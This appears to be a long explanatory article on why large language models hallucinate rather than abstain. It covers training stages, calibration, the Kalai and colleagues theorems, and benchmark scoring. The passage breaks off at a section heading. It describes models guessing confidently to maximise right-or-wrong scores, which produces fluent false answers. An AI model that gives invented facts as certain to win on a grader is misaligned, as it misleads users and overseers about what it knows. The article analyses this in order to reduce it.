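# Why large language models answer almost every query, and what makes them decline

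## Pretraining, RLHF, and the difference between abstaining and refusing

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a user asks about something the model has not learned, it often gives a fluent, specific answer that is false. Researchers call a plausible false statement given as fact a hallucination.

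Birthdays are a good example because nobody can work one out by reasoning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, three popular chatbots each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

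Models do sometimes decline, though. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the same paper, gives figures for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. Training explains most of why models differ so much, and each of its several stages can make a model more or less likely to answer.

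### Predicting the next token

Training begins with pretraining. Software cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the network so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gives the quantity that training minimises, the loss. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, it is

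loss = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

averaged over the training text. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.7 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The formula contains no term for truth. A false sentence that people write often is, for this purpose, a sentence to predict well.

To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities over the vocabulary always sum to one, so there is always a token to pick, even if the training text contained little or nothing about the subject. Stopping also requires picking a token, a special one that marks the end of the text.

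"I don't know" is one possible continuation among many, and it is likely only where training has made it likely. In obituaries, profiles and encyclopedias, the words "her birthday is" are nearly always followed by a date, since people who don't know someone's birthday rarely write a sentence about it. If a date follows 99 times in 100, a model that has learned this pattern well, but has not been trained on a particular person's birthday, might spread 99% of its probability evenly over 365 dates. It would then produce a date almost every time, and the right one about once in 370 attempts. DeepSeek-V3's three different answers look like samples from such a distribution, but they are weak evidence because there are only three and the model has also been through the later stages of training.

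A model that always output "I don't know" would make no factual errors, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, it would be terrible at predicting text, and pretraining would immediately move it away from that behaviour. They also prove that a model which fits its training text well must make certain errors. It is unknown whether developers could make abstention more likely by changing the pretraining text. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on abstention, found no research on the pretraining stage.

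Pretraining also leaves the model with a knowledge cutoff, an imprecise date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *Dated Data* (2024) found large gaps between the cutoffs that developers report and the dates of the document versions that models had absorbed. Web collections made in one year held many older copies of pages, and duplicates had been imperfectly removed.

Users also cannot reliably find a model's training cutoff by asking it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared three dates for each of a range of models: the cutoff stated by the developer, the one the model gave when asked, and the one indicated by tests of its knowledge. For Claude 3 Opus, the developer stated August 2023, the model gave 2021, and the tests found drops in knowledge at April and August 2023. A model's statement about its own cutoff is also a prediction of likely text, so it is a poor guide to when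 the model should decline.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not answer questions as such. Lambert notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. He also gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and fragments of calendar data. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built from that base model, gave Bush's name in a two-sentence answer and stopped.

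Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, brings about this change. It starts with a format in which developers wrap each message in special tokens that mark whether it comes from the user, the assistant or the "system", which supplies background instructions such as today's date. A prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's message, and the model continues from there until it produces the closing marker. The format determines where the response goes, but not whether it is an answer, an admission of ignorance or a refusal.

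In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write example responses, and the model trains to imitate them. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers leave out the user's words, so the model learns to predict only the responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), the model for much later work, used on the order of ten thousand examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million. If every example answers its question, the model learns to follow questions with answers, and the loss doesn't distinguish questions it has the facts to answer from those it doesn't. If some examples say "I don't know", the model becomes more likely to respond that way to similar questions, and it may also do so for questions it could have answered.

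Then come human judgements. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, usually a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, r. The fitting assumes that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

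P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred, and a tie to 50%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero to assign to an abstention. The score for "I don't know" depends on how it compares with other replies. If people tend to pick a confident, detailed reply over a frank admission of ignorance, and cannot check the details, the reward model will reproduce that preference.

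The assistant then trains to produce responses that score highly. *Back to Basics* (2024) and Lambert both give the objective in essentially this form:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response generated by the model, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the reference model, normally the one from which this stage started. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the sum of π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over every possible response, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number β sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. *Back to Basics* observes that without this penalty, the model's text loses coherence as the model is trained toward a higher score.

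The penalty makes it harder for RLHF to teach abstention to a model that rarely abstains. In the ideal solution, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model abstains on a certain question 1% of the time and answers 99% of the time. For the two to become equally common, the reward for abstaining must exceed the reward for answering by β times the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6β. A smaller lead raises the abstention rate but leaves it below 50%. Training also works on responses that the model itself generates, so a response it almost never produces will seldom be scored. The effect RLHF can have on declining therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned by imitation.

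Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judges with an automatic check that compares the response with a known correct answer, for example in mathematics or programming. The reward is usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a common algorithm uses these rewards. The algorithm generates several responses to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

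Suppose one of eight responses is a lucky guess, six are wrong guesses and one is "I don't know". The lucky guess comes out at about +2.6, and training makes it more likely. The others, including the abstention, come out at about −0.4. When all eight score zero, there is no difference to learn from, so a question the model never gets right doesn't encourage abstaining either. Under this reward, a guess with any chance of success beats abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues prove for graded tests. Developers can instead choose a reward that scores an abstention above a wrong answer.

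Some evidence suggests that the stages have opposite effects on abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests using questions that a model should not answer outright, found that post-training as a whole made models better at declining such questions, except when the question left out necessary context. It also found that the stage with verifiable rewards made models worse at declining them.

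Few current models go through these stages once and in order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says that developers of commercial systems keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models used in RLHF. By 2026, according to Lambert, some developers were training separate specialist models and then teaching a single final model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour. The makers of the leading models publish few details of this, so an outsider who finds that a released model rarely says "I don't know" usually can't tell which stage is responsible.

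### Four outcomes

A model can respond to a question with a correct answer, a wrong answer, an abstention or a safety refusal, and the last two look alike from outside. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) provides examples in its test questions, which come in pairs that differ in a single phrase. If a model is asked who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice* and replies "Jane Austen", its answer is correct. If it is asked the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, and names an author, its answer is wrong. If it replies that it has no record of such a book, it is abstaining, which means declining because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. If it is asked for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door and replies that it can't help, that is a safety refusal, which does not depend on whether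 the model has learned how locks work.

The literature often treats abstaining and refusing as the same thing. Wen and colleagues define abstention as any refusal to answer and list three grounds for it: the query itself, the limits of the model's knowledge, and human values. Itai and colleagues follow them. The two are easy to confuse because a model can reply "I'm sorry, I can't provide that" to a request for a fictional person's telephone number or a real private person's. One way to tell them apart is to imagine adding the missing information to the prompt, which would remove the reason to abstain for lack of knowledge but not the reason for a safety refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the two overlap inside the network but remain distinguishable. They should also be measured separately, because a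 model that refuses every dangerous request may still invent an author for *Starlight Reverie*.

Some replies fall between the categories. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for a reply in which a model says it can't answer and then suggests what the answer might be. Ambiguous questions can also produce replies that are hard to classify. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" fits more than one film, so a model that picks one may be right by luck, and researchers have to decide in advance how to count its answer.

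### Calibration, coverage and risk

Abstaining well requires some estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. The estimate may be a probability computed from the model's output or a figure the model states in words. Such estimates are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

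Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table uses invented numbers for 100 questions. Its last two columns show what happens if the model answers only when its confidence is at least the level in that row, and abstains otherwise.

| Confidence | Questions | Right answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 40% | 10% |
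| 60% | 30 | 18 | 70% | 23% |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 100% | 40% |

This model is perfectly calibrated because its accuracy matches its confidence in every row. For example, it gets 36 of 40 questions right at 90% confidence. Its error rate on the questions it answers can still be 10% or 40%, depending on the confidence threshold the developer sets. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) describes as a standard way to judge systems that may decline to answer.

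Calibration alone does not guarantee a useful confidence threshold for answering. Luo and colleagues note that a well-calibrated model that answers only above 80% confidence will keep its error rate below 20%. But a model that gave 60% confidence to every answer and got 60% of them right would also be perfectly calibrated, and its confidence would be useless for choosing which questions to answer. A model that gave 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones would be badly calibrated but could still separate them perfectly.

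Calibration alone does not make a model decline to answer. If a person's birthday was not in its training data, a base model that gives each of 365 dates an equal, small probability is well calibrated. The program generating the text still picks one of those dates, and the reader can't see how low its probability was. Later training can also make calibration worse. GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

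The SimpleQA figures show how much these measures can differ from a count of right answers. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini, with 24% right, above the model that abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, so its coverage was 99% and its risk 76%. The other model got 26% wrong, so its coverage was 48% and its risk 54%, which means it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

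## Theory: why pretraining causes errors and grading rewards guesses

In half of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits its training text well will produce false statements even if the text contains none. In the other half, they explain how counting only right answers favours models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, is a revision of the paper for *Nature* with an added experiment. The pretraining result is a theorem, so its weak points are its assumptions. The argument about grading consists of a very short proof and a claim, not covered by the proof, about how laboratories develop models.

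### Turning a language model into a classifier

Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues formalize this by using a language model as a classifier.

For each question c, let V_c be the set of valid responses and E_c the set of errors. For a birthday in a fixed day-and-month format, V_c contains the right date and "I don't know", and E_c contains the other 364 dates. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors.

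In a hypothetical test called "Is it valid?", half of the items are questions and responses from the training distribution, all of them valid. The other half pair a question with a random one of its errors. A language model can take this test without further training. A response counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of errors that any question has, and as an "error" otherwise. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so the threshold for birthdays is 1/364. A model that has learned Einstein's birthday gives 14 March a probability far above that. A model that has learned nothing about a person might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Every date, including the right one, then falls just below the threshold and counts as an error.

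Write err_iiv for the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong, and err for the share of errors among the responses the model generates. The theorem states that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

For birthdays, the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. One is accepting a wrong date, which happens only if the model gives that date a probability above 1/364. The model then generates the date with that probability when asked the question. In the test, the same date makes up at most half of 1/364 of the items about that person, because only half the test consists of errors. The model therefore generates this error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

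Suppose instead that the classifier rejects a correct date. The model has given little probability to something the training text contains. Probabilities sum to one, so the rest must go to other responses. If δ is small, low-probability responses have about the same total probability under the model as in the training text. Valid responses below the threshold can account for at most 2/364, so nearly all the rest falls on errors.

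The bound can be close to the actual error rate in an extreme case. Suppose every question concerns a person missing from the training text, there are no abstentions, and the model spreads its probability evenly over the dates. The classifier then rejects every correct date and so gets half the test wrong. δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

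The proof does not depend on the design of the network or on generating text one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues say the errors come from fitting the distribution of text at all. They argue that having to continue after writing "was born on", which might seem to explain why a model invents a date, matters no more statistically than the fact that people also speak one word at a time.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

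The responses to which the model gives a probability above the threshold form a group, and δ is the difference between how often the model generates a response from this group and how often the training text contains one. If 80% of the training text falls in the group but only 70% of the model's output does, δ is 0.1.

The pretraining loss pushes this gap towards zero. Multiply the probability of every response in the group by a number s, and rescale so that all the probabilities again sum to one. In the example, the average loss changes by

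−0.8 · log s + log(1 + 0.7 · (s − 1))

At s = 1 the model is unchanged, and the slope of the loss is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, which is −δ, so raising s slightly lowers the loss. A model with a sizeable δ can therefore be improved easily, and training should find this improvement if the network is flexible enough to make it.

This describes what training tends to produce and does not guarantee a small δ for any given model. The evidence from real models is also indirect. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, which fits the argument, but its calibration was measured on multiple-choice questions, while the theorem concerns whole responses.

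δ measures only how closely a model's output matches the training text in one respect, so a small δ isn't the same as calibrated confidence. It isn't a sign of knowledge either, since a model that gives every possible response the same probability has a δ of zero.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters where the classifier cannot avoid errors. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such pattern. Kalai and colleagues define "arbitrary facts" by assuming that the right answer to each question is chosen at random from the possible answers, independently of all other questions. Under this assumption, learning other people's birthdays doesn't help a model with a person missing from its training text.

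A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much is missing from a set of examples by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once by the total number of examples. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, the result is 0.2, so the chance that an eleventh example concerns someone new is roughly 20%. Ten examples are far too few for a reliable estimate, though. Kalai and colleagues call this fraction the singleton rate, sr, and don't count an "I don't know" as an appearance of a fact.

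For arbitrary facts and N training examples, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the second term is about 0.005, and the result depends heavily on N.

| Training examples | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | −0.71, so no constraint |
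| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |

Kalai and colleagues also give a simpler rule that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of those facts appear once in the training data. The theorem comes close to this rule only for very large training sets.

The training text contains nothing about the missing people, so the main step in the proof is to treat their birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. By then the classifier has already labeled each date, so its error rate on these people is at least 50% on average. The general bound multiplies the classifier's error by 2, so a 50% error rate on the missing people becomes a bound equal to their full share, which the singleton rate estimates.

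They also construct a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. It memorises every fact in its training text, including those that appear once, so it makes no errors on them. For a person whose date is not in the text, it abstains as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 0.20, compared with the lower bound of 0.18. The facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many other facts the text leaves out.

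The same construction shows why adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough. The model would abstain more often, but not specifically on the facts it lacks. When someone writes online that they don't know a person's birthday, they are describing their own knowledge, which has little to do with what is missing from a model's training data.

The link between singletons and hallucination comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved that the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. The proof covered text generated without a question and assumed that no unseen statement was far more likely than the average unseen one. The paper's example is a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear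 once, a calibrated model would make up about half of those it generates. The 2025 paper added questions, abstentions and the classifier.

Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. Titles of books and articles should be among these facts, since authors and publishers advertise them widely, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest in *Nature* that this may happen because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

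The general bound also covers models that are too weak for their task. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Models that read tokens have similar trouble counting letters. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out before answering, reliably counts letters. Abstaining is sensible when a model lacks someone's birthday, but for letter counting it is more useful to improve the model.

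### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested these relationships in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on sets of 10,000 film records listing two actors, the title, the director, the genre and the year. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. They then fine-tuned two small T5 models and two small GPT-2 models on invented biographies, and lower singleton rates again went with less hallucination.

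They also varied miscalibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. In T5-small, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times during the last stage of training. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples late increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%.

These results support the direction of the theorem but do not test the inequality itself. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of each effect varied with model type and size, so they used the formula as a guide. A hallucination rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% satisfies the bound only because miscalibration also rose. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the transformers learned the biographies in fine-tuning, not pretraining. The published paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology".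 These initials and affiliations match Kalai and Vempala, so the test had less independent scrutiny than it could have.

Repeating training examples doesn't teach a model to abstain. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models wrote unprompted, and suggest that repetition made the models write more often about facts they had learned well. When the researchers prompted T5-small for specific facts, its accuracy stayed at about the same level as before the repetition. A user who asks about someone missing from the training data would therefore gain little from repetition.

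### The dispute over inevitability

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, though the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, suggests more than the theorem supports. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no factual errors, and the bound allows this because the model's δ is large.

Suppose the training text gives a date for 95% of birthday questions and "I don't know" for the other 5%. This model gives only "I don't know" a probability above the threshold. That response makes up 100% of the model's output but 5% of the text, so δ is 0.95. As a classifier, the model rejects every correct date. Correct dates make up 95% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The bound is then 2 × 0.475 − 0.005 − 0.95 = −0.005, which allows an error rate of zero.

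Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that outputs "I don't know" whenever neither helps. It also makes no errors. Post-training can move a model towards this behaviour because the model's output no longer has to resemble the training text. The theorem therefore allows post-trained models to abstain, but it implies that a model that avoids these errors cannot be calibrated in the sense measured by δ.

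Other researchers argue that hallucination is inevitable. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a result from computability theory by Xu and colleagues. For any set of models that a computer could list, there is a computable "ground truth" on which they all hallucinate. The usual way to prove such a result is to go down the list and define the ground truth so that it differs from each model's output on at least one input. The survey treats this as an innate limitation of all such models.

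Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of hallucination. As *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, this line of work counts any inconsistency between the model and the ground truth as a hallucination. "I don't know" would then count too, unless it were the correct output, so even a model that always abstains would hallucinate. It would not if hallucination meant only a plausible false statement given as fact. The computability result gives no error rate, and a model might fail only on questions that nobody asks.

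Most language models give every string a nonzero probability, so any of them could eventually generate a false one. Hallucination is inevitable in this trivial sense. Kalai and Vempala point out that this hardly matters if the probability is small enough, so they set out to bound the rate of hallucination.

Theorists have since studied error rates in a more abstract setting, where an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings that belong to it. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows the algorithm to keep making errors forever and limits only how often it makes them. For some collections of languages, the algorithm needs to make only finitely many errors, while for others no hallucination rate below 100% is achievable. These rates are for abstract sets of strings, so they don't carry over to chatbots. Kalai and colleagues cite related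 proofs of a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. At one extreme, a model that always abstains makes no errors but produces none of the valid output.

### Applying the theorem to a real model

The theorem's less troubling assumption is that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, and models reproduce some of them. Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise the error rate, though they don't analyze the effect formally.

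The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more restrictive. A first name gives some clue to a person's birth year, and a scholar's field to their dissertation title. With such clues, a model can do better than chance on facts it has never seen, and the singleton bound no longer applies as stated. The theorem also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. For example, someone whose birthday appears in a single obituary may greatly interest one family but nobody else.

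The bound is even harder to apply to a particular released model. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) presents it as a way to estimate hallucination rates from simple statistics of the training data, provided the model is calibrated well enough. Outsiders usually don't have access to those data. Even if they did, they would have to decide which sentences express the same fact, and the result would be a minimum, not an estimate of the actual rate. Post-training can also make δ so large that the bound no longer constrains the rate.

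Even with all these numbers, the theorem gives only an average over many questions, so it can't identify which answers are wrong. It also can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for Kalai's birthday, because post-training and the instruction to respond only if it knew could each have led the model to abstain.

### Why guessing is the best strategy on most tests

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule, a model that aims for the highest expected score should never abstain. An answer's expected score equals its probability of being right, and since some possible answer must be right, at least one has an expected score above 0. For example, if the model has no information about a person's birthday, guessing any date earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the 0 it would get for abstaining.

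Kalai and colleagues call this proof trivial. It also applies to a model that can search the web, when the search leaves the answer uncertain.

They examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards to see how common such scoring is. The subjects ranged from graduate-level science (GPQA) to repairing real software (SWE-bench). Nine of the ten marked responses as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention may score lower than a hallucinated answer, because the grading models are told to give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as hallucinations.

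The ten benchmarks were popular in mid-2025 and are not a random sample. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, also has tests on which "I don't know" can be the right answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but calibration error does not measure hallucination, since a model that always answered wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) criticizes benchmarks on the same grounds, but the eight it names are all among these ten, so it adds little independent support.

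### Stating the price of an error

Penalising wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability q of being right can expect to score q − (1 − q)L by answering. This is above zero when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make it worth answering only above a confidence of t, the penalty should therefore be

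L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. The 2025 paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which is an error, since a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two-thirds. The *Nature* version gives 3.

The table illustrates the effect with the hypothetical calibrated model from earlier, giving its total score for three ways of choosing which questions to answer. The model got 36 of 40 questions right at 90% confidence, 18 of 30 at 60% and 6 of 30 at 20%.

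| Questions answered | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence only | 36 | 32 | 24 | 0 |
| 90% and 60% | 54 | 38 | 6 | −90 |
| All | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model gets the highest expected score by answering every question. With a penalty of 1 point, it does better to leave blank the questions it has a 20% chance of getting right, and with a penalty of 3, the 60% questions as well. With a penalty of 9, answering the 90% questions gives the same expected score as leaving them blank.

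This arithmetic is not new. Kalai and colleagues credit a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input, and several national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers. The proposal to state the penalty in each question is newer, though it has a precedent in a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues would do this in established benchmarks instead of adding specialised hallucination tests, which rarely appear on leaderboards.

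If graders don't state the penalty for wrong answers, a high penalty favours models that abstain often and a low one favours models that guess, so the ranking depends on a number the models can't take into account. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well at every level by adjusting how often it abstains, an ability Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. The drawback, as the *Nature* version acknowledges, is that real users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it needs to be.

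In their *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing hallucination, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time. The model answers twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the average score per question without the method, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated |
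|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at the first column of scores would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the method raises every score whether or not the question states the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the penalty also improves the models' scores even when the method isn't used. GPT-5's score, for example, rises from 0.05 to 0.18.

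Kalai and colleagues also report that the method helps when the question states that there is no penalty. Abstaining is pointless in that case, so they changed the method to pick the better of the two answers, and this result is not evidence about abstention. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

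Changing only the instructions can greatly affect how often a model answers. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of the questions when the prompt contained only the question, but to 1.5% when the prompt stated that abstaining earned nothing. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Much of its abstention evidently depended on the prompt, since the same network could produce an answer to nearly every question.

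Some evaluation reports have begun to count errors against a model. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. They consider this better than plain accuracy, although it sets the same 50% confidence threshold for answering in every use, even though a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the weight limit of a lift.

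### From leaderboards to training

The proof about guessing describes a test-taker that tries to maximise its score. Running a benchmark on a finished model doesn't change the model, so benchmarks can encourage guessing only if developers train models to do well on them or use the scores to decide which models and methods to keep.

Kalai and colleagues state that developers effectively optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms, but they cite no evidence for this. In its blog post about their paper, OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" when he presented it in a talk.

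The claim is still plausible. Developers advertise their benchmark results, and three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, so they have seen how at least one laboratory makes decisions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also often uses the same right-or-wrong rule as the benchmarks, and when it does, the rule affects the model directly, even if nobody looks at a leaderboard.

OpenAI's own models are evidence against a strong version of the claim that leaderboards lead models to guess. In the *Nature* tests, o4-mini left 2.6% of SimpleQA questions unanswered and GPT-5-mini left 63.2%, though both came from the same company and faced much the same leaderboards. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, but any leaderboard penalty for abstaining did not stop OpenAI from releasing it.

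A direct test would train or select the same model under two scoring rules and compare how often each version abstains. The *Nature* experiment used already trained models and changed only the prompts, the scoring and the method of producing an answer.

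## Experiments on imitating example answers

The effect of supervised fine-tuning is easier to test directly than that of leaderboards, because researchers can fine-tune copies of one base model on different example answers and compare the results. Much of this work tests an argument that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made in a talk at Berkeley in 2023.

### One example, two models

People write example answers from what they know, and they can't see what the model learned in pretraining. Schulman argued that a correct example can therefore teach a model to make things up. In one example from his talk, reported by the news site The Decoder, the question is what the spin-off film about the Star Wars character Han Solo was called, and the answer is "Solo".

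Suppose model A's pretraining text covers the film, and model B's ends before anyone had announced it. A writer who has seen the film gives "Solo" as the example answer. Model A has already stored this answer, so the example teaches it to answer questions from what it has stored. Model B can lower its loss only by memorising this one answer or by giving more probability to film titles in general. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, an essay that expands on the talk, Goldberg (2023) considers memorising harmless but of little use, since developers want the model to handle questions outside the examples. If model B generalises, it learns to produce a plausible title without having stored the fact.

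Suppose the writer has never heard of the film and writes "I don't know". This is a good example for model B, but it teaches model A to withhold a fact it has, and the fine-tuning loss is the same in both cases.

Another model may also write the example answers. In 2023 developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and Schulman predicted that these models would learn to hallucinate more often. Goldberg added that the small models might also copy ChatGPT in declining questions they could have answered.

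Before the talk, Leo Gao had described the same problem for imitation in general in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). For example, a model that imitates a person who is better at mental arithmetic than it is will use a calculator too rarely for its own ability.

Schulman's argument assumes that fine-tuning doesn't teach model B the fact. A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning all of a network's weights is essentially more pretraining, so it should teach the model that the film is called "Solo". Experiments can test whether it does.

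### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

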